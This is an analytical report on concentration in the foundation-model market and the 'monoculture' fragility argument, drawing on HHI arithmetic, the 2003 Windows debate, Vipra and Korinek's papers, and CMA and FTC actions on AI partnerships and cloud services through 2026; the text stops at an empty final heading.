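# Market Concentration in Foundation Models and the Monoculture Argument in Competition Policy

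## What is the monoculture argument, and how does it connect market share to fragility?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) to describe models that are unfinished on their own but serve as the basis for many products. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Training the largest models takes more computing power and data than most organisations can get, so a few companies supply the most capable models and many businesses build on them.

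Competition authorities normally worry about how a concentrated market affects prices, quality and innovation. The monoculture argument adds a concern about fragility. If nearly everyone relies on the same supplier, a single fault, attack or withdrawal of access can affect nearly everyone at once.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Geer, Jardine and Leverett use the version that runs up to 10,000 in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020), and treat anything above 2,500 as very concentrated. This report uses a scale from near 0 to 1, where the same threshold is 0.25, the score for four equal firms. A monopoly scores 1, and three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 0.38.

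A monoculture is a state in which many users depend on the same system, or on systems that share the same weaknesses. (The second half of that definition matters a lot. Five firms with equal shares have an HHI of only 0.2, but if all five sell products with the same flaw, their customers still live in a monoculture.)

Geer, Jardine and Leverett describe two such failures. In 2016 attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that translated web names into network addresses, and about 69 internet businesses, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter, temporarily lost service. Dyn was a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread over a weekend to about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries. The devices belonged to separate organisations, but all ran unpatched versions of Windows with the same security hole.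 Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument is a chain:

1. A few suppliers hold most of the market.
2. Many users depend on them, and cannot switch quickly when something goes wrong.
3. Users of the same supplier inherit the same faults.
4. A fault therefore strikes all of these users together, and they cannot cover for one another.
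5. No single buyer or seller takes the full harm into account. A buyer compares models on price and quality and has little reason to ask how many others have picked the same one. A supplier that goes down loses revenue and reputation, but other people bear much of the damage.

Without the last step, there might be fragility but not much of a case for intervention, since buyers would pay for variety until it stopped being worth the money. That step also has the least evidence behind it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that little literature exists on the gap between the cyber risk a business has reason to reduce and the risk society would want it to reduce. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, warns that harm to third parties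 does not by itself prove that a market has failed. The argument therefore also needs to establish that the neglected harm is large and that a remedy would cost less than the harm.

### Windows, 2003

The argument came into competition policy through a dispute over Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven computer-security specialists for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that most of the world's computers were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time because they ran Microsoft's operating systems, and that only variety could change that. The report extended this engineering point to monopoly by arguing that Microsoft used a wide range of practices to lock users into its platform, and that the lock-in itself endangered society.

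They proposed requiring Microsoft to offer equally good versions of Office, Internet Explorer and other programs on a long list of rival platforms. They also proposed limiting any operating system to half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

Picker (2004), in *Cyber Security*, accepted that sensible individual choices can add up to a foolish collective one, and that ordinary users probably give no thought to software diversity, though large organisations might, and could mix some Linux and Mac machines with their Windows ones. But he doubted that forced diversity was the right remedy. He compared ten connected computers running ten different operating systems with ten isolated computers all running Windows. Another computer is cheap, but another operating system is very expensive, and the application programs that make it useful cost more still. For critical systems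 he therefore preferred autarky, his term for keeping machines off the public network.

Picker also challenged the farming analogy behind the word "monoculture". Earlier writers had cited American cotton and the boll weevil as a warning, but the harvested area grew from about 19 million acres to about 31 million as the weevil crossed the cotton belt between 1892 and 1922. Growers coped by switching to early-blooming varieties and drier land, and Picker concluded that the speed of adaptation might matter more than existing variety. He also observed that Geer and his co-authors gave no reason to think their 50% cap would work. He argued that a terrorist who wanted to bring down the whole network would attack every sizable operating system.

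Both sides had backers with an interest in the outcome. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) described the CCIA as close to most of Microsoft's major competitors, and Picker's first footnote lists Microsoft among the funders of his research. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts that Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the report came out.

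Schneier (2010), who had co-written the report, still thought monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* but found three flaws in the analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down may well be safer than two in less expert hands. Third, two or three products offer far less diversity than South America's hundreds of potato varieties. The internet engineer Bradner (2004) had already raised this last problem. He estimated that with ten vendors who shared no code, an attack would put only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk, but he did not expect the market to produce more than about three.

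### From operating systems to foundation models

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues applied the idea to AI, using the term homogenization for the way many applications are built on the same few models and inherit their faults. In their history of the field, applications came to share more with each technical advance, first learning algorithms with machine learning, then network designs with deep learning, and finally the models themselves with foundation models. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5.

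Bommasani and colleagues' chapter on security compares a foundation model to an operating system, which ties it fairly directly to the Windows dispute. The chapter describes several ways one model can cause failures in many applications. An attacker can plant malicious examples in the training data, and the damage may carry over to every adapted version. In one experiment they cite, altering two of three million training examples was enough for a targeted attack on an image-and-text model. A model that has memorised private data can leak it through any product built on it. An attacker can also flood the provider with requests that require a lot of computation, denying service to everyone.

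The same chapter also presents the counterargument that applications inherit a model's protections as well as its weaknesses. A provider that serves thousands of customers can spend far more on security than any of them could alone. The chapter calls a model in this protective role a security choke point.

The old objections seem to apply only partly to foundation models. Schneier's point about local differences seems weaker for a model that customers reach over the internet, because they all depend on the provider's servers, and a customer's firewall does not help when those are down. His point still applies somewhat to faults in the model itself, since customers add their own instructions, checks and human review. Picker prefers isolation, and a hospital could survive an outage or a withdrawal of access by keeping a copy of a downloadable model on its own machines, but the copy would still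 contain the original's flaws. A business that buys access to a hosted model, like Amazon in Picker's essay, cannot protect itself by leaving the network.

Bommasani and colleagues also expected that, if scale proved critical, the market would become a monopoly or oligopoly like those in defence and chip manufacturing. But they thought homogenization depended on more than the number of firms, because models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar errors, whoever builds them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore widened the definition of algorithmic monoculture from everyone using the same system to everyone using systems built from shared parts. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures coincide, but sharing a foundation model did so only in some cases, depending on how developers adapted it.

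Vipra and Korinek (2023) later listed this kind of fragility among the systemic risks of a concentrated market. But none of these works quantifies the fragility that a given market share produces.

### A worked example

The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from the works above. Suppose every user relies on exactly one supplier, and supplier *i* serves a share *s_i* of all users. Each supplier fails in a given month with probability *p*, and a failure cuts off all of its users. Every pair of suppliers has the same failure correlation *r*, which ranges from 0 (they fail independently) to 1 (they always fail together).

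The share of users who lose service is the sum of the shares of the suppliers that fail. Since the shares add up to one, its mean is simply *p*. For the variance, each supplier contributes *s_i*² × *p*(1−*p*), and each ordered pair contributes *s_i* *s_j* × *r* *p*(1−*p*). The squared shares add up to the HHI, written *H*, and the cross-products add up to 1−*H*. Hence:

variance = *p*(1−*p*) [*H* + *r*(1−*H*)]

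With *p* = 1%:

| Market | *H* | Mean share cut off | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance that some supplier fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1 | 1% | 9.95 | 1% | 1% |
| Two equal, independent | 0.5 | 1% | 7.04 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Five equal, independent | 0.2 | 1% | 4.45 | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| Five equal, *r* = 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% | 7.71 | 2.95% | 0.5% |

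(A pairwise correlation does not settle the last two columns. The bottom row assumes that in half of all months one shared cause decides the fate of all five suppliers together, and that in the other half each fails or survives on its own.)

If *p* is fixed, concentration does not change the average loss, and someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer five suppliers to one. The monoculture argument therefore works only if harm grows faster than the number of victims. This would happen if a hospital could send patients to its neighbours when it alone went down, but not when they all did. Geer, Jardine and Leverett give a median cost of $77,200 for a security breach at one organisation and $999,500 for an event that involved several. This is only weak evidence that harm grows this way, because those are costs per event, and an event with more victims would cost more anyway.

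*p* is also unlikely to stay fixed. Geer and colleagues argue that attackers go where the users are, and that a defender who stops 99.9% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of about 4,600. They also report that large organisations take longer than small ones to patch known vulnerabilities. But they find gains from scale in virus detection and spam filtering. It is an open question which effect is larger for foundation models. If the gains from scale are large enough, a concentrated market could have both lower average loss and rarer failures.

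Competition makes failures more frequent but smaller. If each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, replacing one supplier with five independent ones raises the chance of at least one failure to about 4.9% and lowers the chance that everything fails to one in ten billion. This benefits a society that fears a total outage, but harms an organisation that connects all five systems to the same network, because, as Schneier pointed out, an intruder needs to breach only the weakest one. The 50% cap of 2003 looks better by this calculation than its critics allowed, since even two independent suppliers make a total failure a hundred times rarer. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they aren't if Picker's determined attacker goes after both systems at once.

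Merger control, break-ups and help for new entrants all act on *H*, but they may leave *r* unchanged if the new firms train on the same data, copy the same methods or rent the same data centres. The reverse is also possible, because a firm can add diversity without giving up any market share. In 2006, for example, Microsoft announced that it would scramble the code of Windows Vista so that one attack would be less likely to work on every copy. At *r* = 0.5, going from five equal suppliers to an unlimited number of tiny ones would lower the standard deviation only from 7.7 to 7.0 points, while keeping the five and halving *r* would lower it to 6.3.

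## What did Vipra and Korinek argue, and how has their case changed?

The worked example took market shares as given. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain why a few suppliers are likely to hold most of the market for the best models. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the paper in September 2023. (Brookings takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The authors report no company funding for the article.)

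### Why the best models tend toward monopoly

Vipra and Korinek's argument starts from costs. A developer pays a large sum to train a model, much less to adapt it to a particular use, and very little for each answer it produces. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The more answers a developer sells, the lower the training cost per answer, so one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. In a footnote, Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer would be the most efficient arrangement if only production costs mattered, because rivals who train similar models duplicate the expense.

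A hypothetical example shows when this matters. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. A single supplier that sells ten billion answers has an average cost of two cents per answer. If five suppliers each train a model and split the same demand, their average cost is six cents. If demand grows to a trillion answers, the difference almost vanishes (1.01 cents against 1.05). But if the cost of training also rises to $10 billion, the averages return to two and six cents. So the tendency toward monopoly depends on whether training costs grow faster than demand.

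The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, which makes it cheaper for one company to serve many industries than for many companies to serve one each. Newcomers also struggle to get computing power, data and engineers. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models. Large technology companies control much of the data that is not freely available on the web, and a new entrant often has to hire its engineers away from the leaders.

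Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, those less capable than the best at a given time, because smaller models need less computing power and many more engineers can build them. A leaked memo by a Google engineer had gone further, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting advantage because small models trained on the output of large ones could nearly match them. Vipra and Korinek respond by citing later research, which found that such imitations do well on general questions but lack the breadth and depth of the originals.

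### Three systemic risks

Vipra and Korinek then imagine adapted versions of one model making decisions in search, advertising, design, manufacturing and customer service, and list three ways this could go wrong:

1. Downstream models inherit the original's biases or errors, and nobody notices until they are in use. If a model understands consumer demand through gender stereotypes, for example, firms across the economy may make too much of some goods and too little of others.
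2. The provider withdraws access. It may be tempted to do so once it competes with its own customers, and businesses that depend on the model could become unviable.
3. An attacker poisons the training data, which security measures and data audits at the training stage can protect against.

They add that models can turn out to have abilities nobody trained them for, as when GPT-3 proved able to write code, so these risks have no obvious upper limit.

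Only the second risk strictly needs a powerful supplier, since competing models trained on similar data can share the other two.

Vipra and Korinek treat the three risks as a case of the poor quality that economists expect from monopolies. They argue that a supplier has little reason to spend on quality when its customers cannot easily leave, so the market will not fix these risks and regulators have to step in. This seems too quick, because it treats customers' inability to leave and harm to third parties as one problem, and competition only helps with the first.

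Vipra and Korinek also say in their executive summary that concentration may lead producers to internalize safety risks better, meaning that they take more account of harm to others. Both claims could be true, since a supplier with the whole market has more business to lose in a general failure, but its customers have no other supplier to switch to. Vipra and Korinek do not measure which effect is larger.

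### Is a concentrated industry safer?

In the worked example, the probability *p* that a supplier fails was the same in every market. Vipra and Korinek give some reasons to think that concentration raises *p* and others to think that it lowers it.

Competition may raise *p*. Developers in a race may skimp on safety research and release models before society has safeguards ready, and regulators find it harder to monitor many companies than a few. In this scenario, Vipra and Korinek prefer a monopoly held by a responsible developer to breakneck competition. That preference depends heavily on the developer being responsible, and they note that the profit motive could push even developers who say they put safety first to compromise on it.

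Concentration may raise *p* too. Monopoly profits can pay for larger training runs, and a dominant firm can demand better terms from its suppliers of chips and talent, so more powerful models may arrive sooner, with more ways to malfunction. A rich industry can also capture its regulators, getting them to serve its interests.

Competition can still protect against large outages when rivals cut a good many corners, but only if their failures are close to independent. Suppose a monopolist fails in 1% of months, while five equal rivals, working in a hurry, each fail in 2%. The average loss doubles. But if the five fail independently, the standard deviation of the share of users cut off is 6.3 percentage points, against 9.95 for the monopolist, and each rival would have to fail in about 5.2% of months for the two to match. With a failure correlation of 0.5, they would match at about 1.7%, which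 is below the 2% assumed here.

That calculation covers faults that hurt a supplier's own users. Much of the paper's safety discussion is about models that could harm everyone, for example in the hands of a malicious user, and one supplier's failure is enough to cause that harm. If five independent suppliers each have a 2% chance of failure in a given month, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, against 1% for the monopolist. People who mainly fear outages and people who mainly fear catastrophic misuse can therefore accept the same figures and disagree about how many suppliers there should be.

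### Contestability plus utility regulation

Vipra and Korinek want governments both to keep the market contestable and to regulate the leading developers. A market is contestable when new firms can enter easily enough to keep competitive pressure on existing ones. To keep it that way, authorities would watch for below-cost pricing, purchases of start-ups, and vertical integration, which combines successive stages of production within one firm or through contracts. In this market, those stages include cloud computing, model development and applications. Governments would regulate the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with audits, standards for safety and reliability, equal access for customers, and perhaps licences or price caps.

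Neither part aims to increase the number of suppliers. Vipra and Korinek say outright that regulators should not determine how many firms take part, and a contestable market can have an HHI of 1. Even break-ups, which they keep as a last resort, would separate functions rather than split a developer into rivals. For instance, investors in a frontier developer might have to stay out of cloud computing or search.

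The remedy is meant to reduce both *p* and the damage from each failure. Audits and reliability standards should make failures rarer, equal-access rules would stop a provider from cutting off a competitor, and common technical standards would make switching easier. Vipra and Korinek also ask whether some critical systems should avoid foundation models altogether, which is close to Picker's preference for isolation.

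The two parts can also work against each other. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, and Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that large companies bear it more easily than small ones, so the regulation may entrench the firms it is meant to restrain. They leave antitrust authorities to compensate for this.

### Are large AI developers like large banks?

For systemic risk, Vipra and Korinek borrow from financial regulation. International rules make large banks hold capital in proportion to their risks, and regulators watch the systemically important ones more closely. Under their proposal, a frontier developer would have to invest in safety research in proportion to the risk it poses. It would also have to disclose basic facts about its models (size, architecture, kinds of training data), their results on a set of evaluations, and its safety precautions. Researchers would get freer access to the models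 than commercial users do.

The disclosure half carries over fairly well. The capital half is weaker, because capital absorbs losses after a failure, whereas safety research is supposed to prevent one. A hospital whose model has just failed gets no help from its supplier's research budget. The closest thing to a capital buffer is probably multi-homing, in which a customer uses several suppliers at once or keeps a tested alternative ready, but then the customer holds the buffer. Regulators can also measure a bank's capital in money, but they can't tell from a developer's safety budget how much risk it removed.

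The evidence from banking on whether concentration is dangerous is also inconclusive. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found crises less likely where a few banks dominated. One common explanation is that such banks earn higher profits, which cushion them against losses. Another is that supervisors can monitor a few banks more closely than many, and AI safety researchers make the same argument about AI developers.

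Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, had already described the opposite mechanism, in which banks with market power charge more for loans and the higher rates push borrowers into riskier projects. Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe (2009), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, measured competition separately from concentration, by how closely banks' revenues follow their costs. Across 45 countries, they found fewer crises where banks competed harder and more where the banking system was concentrated.

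These results conflict on concentration but agree more on competition. Beck and his co-authors also found that policies restricting competition were associated with greater fragility. That gives some support to keeping a concentrated market open to entry, but not to the assumption that concentration by itself makes a system fragile. The evidence is about loans and bank runs, so it can only suggest what to look for in AI. The profit cushion, for example, is of little use to companies that sell at close to cost, as AI developers were soon doing.

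### The 2024 revision

The paper went through several versions. In April 2024, Korinek and Vipra (2024) presented a draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, to a panel of the journal Economic Policy. Its section on homogenization still covered inherited errors and poisoned data, but the draft no longer listed withdrawal of access or included the bank analogy. *AI monopolies*, the journal's summary of the draft, still warned of "errors and attacks in a single point of failure".

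*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), which appeared on 2 October 2024, has no section on homogenization. Korinek and Vipra therefore dropped it between April and October, and they give no reason in the October text. They did not bring it back in the November version's discussion of concentration. *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025.

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described one model, GPT-4, as having a clear lead. A year later, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and by November the count was 16. They relied on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. In September 2024, OpenAI's top model had only about a 52% chance of beating Google's and a 57% chance of beating Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

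Prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. They had already written this in April, about OpenAI and Google alone. If competition stayed that fierce, they say, there would be little reason to worry about concentration. That holds for prices, but the market could still be fragile if the rivals' models share faults.

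Customers had also spread out much less than capabilities. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took 30%, and Google took 7%. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate suppliers, these three shares contribute 0.25 to the HHI. If one counts by the underlying model, which is what matters for a monoculture, they contribute 0.48. (Spending figures leave out models that people download for free, so the true number for all use was probably somewhat lower.)

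Korinek and Vipra worry about tipping, in which one or a few firms take over a contested market, rather than homogenization. This happened with digital platforms. Many firms entered and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others, until the losses drove others out and the winners began to collect monopoly profits. On this view, prices near cost don't show that a market will stay competitive, because firms that cannot recover their training costs must eventually leave or find a richer owner.

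Foundation models are only partly comparable to platforms. They have similar economies of scale, and their users are also slow to switch. But people gain little from others using ChatGPT, so the network effects that helped social media markets tip are much weaker. User data improves models but isn't the main source of progress. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market was also growing. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether spending or the market will grow faster.

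Their second worry is vertical integration, especially where a cloud company controls the computing power that a developer depends on. They acknowledge that integration can also lower prices, since an integrated firm adds one markup instead of the two that separate firms would add.

The most distinctive addition is what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, then use that generation to build the one after it. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage keeps growing. A model that could improve itself without human help would give its owner a large monopoly. The 2023 paper mentioned self-improving models only as something that might change the situation later.

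To weaken the loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers share research results, disclose their model designs and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. These measures would help rivals keep up, but they might also make the rivals' models more alike, which would lower the HHI while raising the correlation between their failures. The paper no longer has the section on homogenization, where Korinek and Vipra could have discussed this drawback.

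Vipra and Korinek's treatment of safety also became more one-sided. In the October text, they warn that efforts to increase competition may "squarely collide" with safety regulation, and that competition may have to give way if AI becomes dangerous enough. They dropped the April draft's argument that monopoly profits could speed up the arrival of dangerous models.

### The market in 2026

The shake-out had not happened by the spring of 2026. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80%. The brief also shows that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price point rose from two to eight in three years, and that each tends to keep that position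 for only a few months.

The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", and says that data on market shares is difficult to obtain. The HHI can't be calculated without those shares, and the developer counts are a poor substitute. Eight equal suppliers would give an HHI of 0.125, but if one of the eight had 70% of the customers, the HHI would be at least 0.49. Nearly all the leading models also come from the United States or China. The OECD warns that countries which import their AI services are exposed to disruptions, export controls and selective access. This is the withdrawal risk described in the 2023 paper, applied to whole economies.

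Models that anyone can download seem to have reduced dependence on the leading companies. The OECD says open-source development has made entry cheaper, put pressure on incumbents' prices and reduced reliance on a few providers, though common standards and bundled products can draw users back toward a few companies. Cheaper models may not make AI cheaper to use, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots. According to the brief, security worries are also likely to raise switching costs and favour large companies that can sell a model and its protection together.

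The OECD lists self-improving models among the forces that may entrench early leaders. The rapid turnover at its frontier is only weak evidence that no single developer has already moved out of its rivals' reach, because the frontier contains only models with a public price. The feedback loop depends on whatever models a developer uses internally, so a company could be pulling ahead in private while the public lead changes hands every few months.

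## What have the British and American competition authorities said and done?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a study of the foundation model market in September 2023. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, began a study of AI partnerships in January 2024. Both authorities have written a good deal about how a few companies might come to control foundation models. They have written less about fragility, and what they have written mostly concerns cloud computing.

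### The CMA's worries about foundation models

For the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), officials gathered evidence from more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses that use their models, consumer groups and academics. They did not forecast whether the market would concentrate. Instead they described a range of outcomes, from good to worrying, and asked questions whose answers would help decide between them:

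- Will developers need data that they can't get from public sources?
- Will models keep getting larger?
- Will one general model do the work of many specialised ones?
- Does a developer need cutting-edge performance to compete?
- Will large technology companies and early movers have an advantage?
- Will open-source models remain a key part of the market?

A yes to any of the first five questions would favour a few large suppliers, while a yes to the last would favour new entrants. On size, the CMA cited estimates that it cost about $1.3 million to train GPT-3 and $10 million to train Google's PaLM, both far below the figure Vipra and Korinek gave for GPT-4.

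Some of these questions also matter for fragility. If one general model does the work of many specialised ones, its faults affect more industries. But the CMA was asking about competition and consumer protection, and it left safety and security to the government and other regulators, apart from about a page on how AI safety and competition interact.

By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. Its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), named three risks. Companies that control computing power, data or expertise might withhold them from rivals. Companies that already dominate search, phones or office software might steer their users towards particular models. And partnerships between large technology companies and developers might extend the large companies' existing power. All three risks are about competition, and the CMA described the resulting harm as less choice, lower quality and higher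 prices.

One paragraph of the update comes close to the monoculture argument. The CMA wrote that "diversity and choice underpin resilience in our economy" and help to avoid over-dependence on a handful of firms. It thought this especially important because finance, healthcare, defence and transport might all come to use foundation models. It therefore wanted competition between fully independent developers and real diversity in the models that businesses deploy for any given use.

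That last point improves on counting suppliers. If every hospital uses the same model to read scans, hospitals gain no protection from banks using a different one. The HHI for the whole market could be low even if each industry had its own monoculture.

"Independent" seems to mean free of another company's control, which doesn't rule out shared training data. The CMA's six principles for the industry, which it urged but did not order companies to follow, have a similar gap. They cover access to inputs, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA defined diversity as variety in model types, release methods and business models. By that definition, an open-source model and a paid one add to diversity even if they fail on the same inputs.

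### What the partnership reviews found

The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. It accepted that independent developers might need such deals to succeed, but suspected that companies had structured some of them to stay outside the merger rules. It was most concerned about deals where a partner already controlled an important input or route to market, where the models were highly capable, and where one partner gained influence over what the other developed.

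The CMA then reviewed the three best-known partnerships under its merger powers and concluded each time that it had no jurisdiction. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK turnover and its overlap with Amazon were too small for their deal to qualify. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. Because the CMA lacked jurisdiction, it did not assess whether the partnerships were harmful, so these decisions are not evidence that they are harmless.

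The FTC opened a 6(b) study, which does not depend on merger rules and lets it compel companies to supply information without alleging that they broke the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for their partnership agreements, the reasons for them, their practical effects and the companies' own analyses of competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

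According to public reports, Microsoft has invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon has invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, for a total of $24.3 billion. In return, the cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also got rights to be consulted, some control, and exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers got discounted computing power and had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

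FTC staff call this last arrangement circular spending. In a hypothetical deal where a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, most of the money comes back to the cloud company as revenue. Staff suggested that cloud companies may use this arrangement to reduce their potential losses.

Staff listed three areas to watch:

1. Other developers may find it harder to get computing power and engineers.
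2. Contracts and technical barriers may make it costly for a developer to change clouds or use several.
3. The cloud companies see sensitive information about their partners' models, finances and customers, and could use it to build competing products.

The list does not include fragility. Staff also did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

Even so, the second item bears directly on fragility, because a developer that can use only one cloud fails whenever that cloud does. Suppose that in a given month each of two developers has a 1% chance of failing through its own fault, and each cloud has a 1% chance of failing. The developers' failures are independent if they use separate clouds, but have a correlation of about 0.5 if they share one, even though the developers have no owner, data or code in common. Five developers of equal size on one cloud would have an HHI of 0.2, but the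 share of users cut off would vary about as much as it would with independent suppliers and an HHI of 0.6.

The real partnerships fell somewhere in between. Anthropic had both Amazon and Google as partners, which gave it some protection if it could move work between them quickly. Moving work is difficult because each company's own AI chips are available only through its own cloud, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. OpenAI was more exposed. According to the CMA, Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider in 2023 for OpenAI's research, products and the service that lets other businesses build on its models.

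Microsoft later loosened those terms. In January 2025 it allowed OpenAI to buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it, and in October 2025 it gave up that right of first refusal. This was good for competition between clouds. It also made OpenAI better able to survive the failure of one cloud, if it keeps its products ready to run on another.

### Cloud computing and the CrowdStrike outage

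In March 2023, before it looked at AI partnerships, the FTC invited comments on the cloud industry. It asked how much parts of the economy relied on a small number of providers and what that meant for data security.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote on X that such incidents show how concentration can create fragile systems.

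The outage only partly supports Khan's remark. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed. The damage was so wide because large organisations ran CrowdStrike's software on essential machines, and because the update went out to all of them at once. CrowdStrike could have contained the damage, without losing any market share, by sending the update to a few machines first. Windows is a better example of Khan's point, since Mac and Linux machines did not crash.

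In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. The summary of the CMA's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), reports that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. In basic infrastructure (processing, storage and networking), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of sales across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5–10%. Those ranges put the HHI between about 0.18 and 0.34, so the market may or may not cross the usual threshold of 0.25, even though two firms make most of the sales.

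The inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well, for three reasons. The market was concentrated and hard to enter. Customers who wanted to leave or use a second cloud faced technical obstacles and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Microsoft's licensing terms put AWS and Google at a disadvantage when customers wanted to run Microsoft software on those two companies' clouds. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The group calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market.

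All of this is about price, choice, quality and innovation. The summary does not mention outages or resilience, although it calls cloud services critical infrastructure.

These facts would be more worrying in a study of outages, because a customer who can't switch clouds in a year can't switch in an afternoon. Large customers often use several clouds, but they usually spend most of their money with one, and using two is not the same as having a backup. If a company runs its payroll on one cloud and its website on another, an outage at either will disrupt part of its business.

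### Voluntary steps and a Microsoft investigation

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to impose rules on their conduct. As the law firm Macfarlanes notes, the CMA's Board decided not to prioritise those investigations. In the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the Board accepted voluntary steps from both companies and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

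The companies agreed to let UK customers move their data out for free for at least 180 days when they switch even one service. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds simultaneously, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Tech Policy Press calls the commitments non-binding, which is true as far as the CMA's powers go. But both companies promised to write the new fee terms into UK contracts, so customers should be able to enforce that part themselves.

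Here the Board did discuss fragility, writing that customers are less able to withstand the failure of one provider because it is hard to build systems across several clouds. Making it easier to use several providers could therefore reduce disruption during outages, including for people who use public services. This version of the monoculture argument is more practical than the one in the 2024 update because it identifies a way for customers to protect themselves and some obstacles to remove.

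Free data transfers help a customer who plans to leave, but a customer whose cloud fails needs a second copy that already works, and has to pay for it every month. Both companies are also adopting the same standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds. The CMA hopes this will make switching easier, but a security flaw in a shared standard could affect both clouds at once.

The Board said the effect of the steps remained to be seen. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026, after a review, the CMA thought AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers to switching clouds and using several. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a call for evidence on 19 November about two of the technical obstacles: tools that control who may use a system, and Kubernetes, software that manages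 applications across many machines.

The CMA's Microsoft investigation began in May 2026 and covers bundling, default settings and how well rival products work with Microsoft's. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), also from 16 October, proposes to designate the company. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

This case may matter more for foundation models than the cloud one. Microsoft is building AI assistants into programs that most UK businesses already use, and if most offices accept the default, they will rely on the same assistant without anyone having compared it with the alternatives. The CMA wants businesses to be able to mix AI tools from different suppliers, mainly for the sake of productivity and price. That would probably also make a monoculture less likely.

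### Can fragility count as a harm in law?

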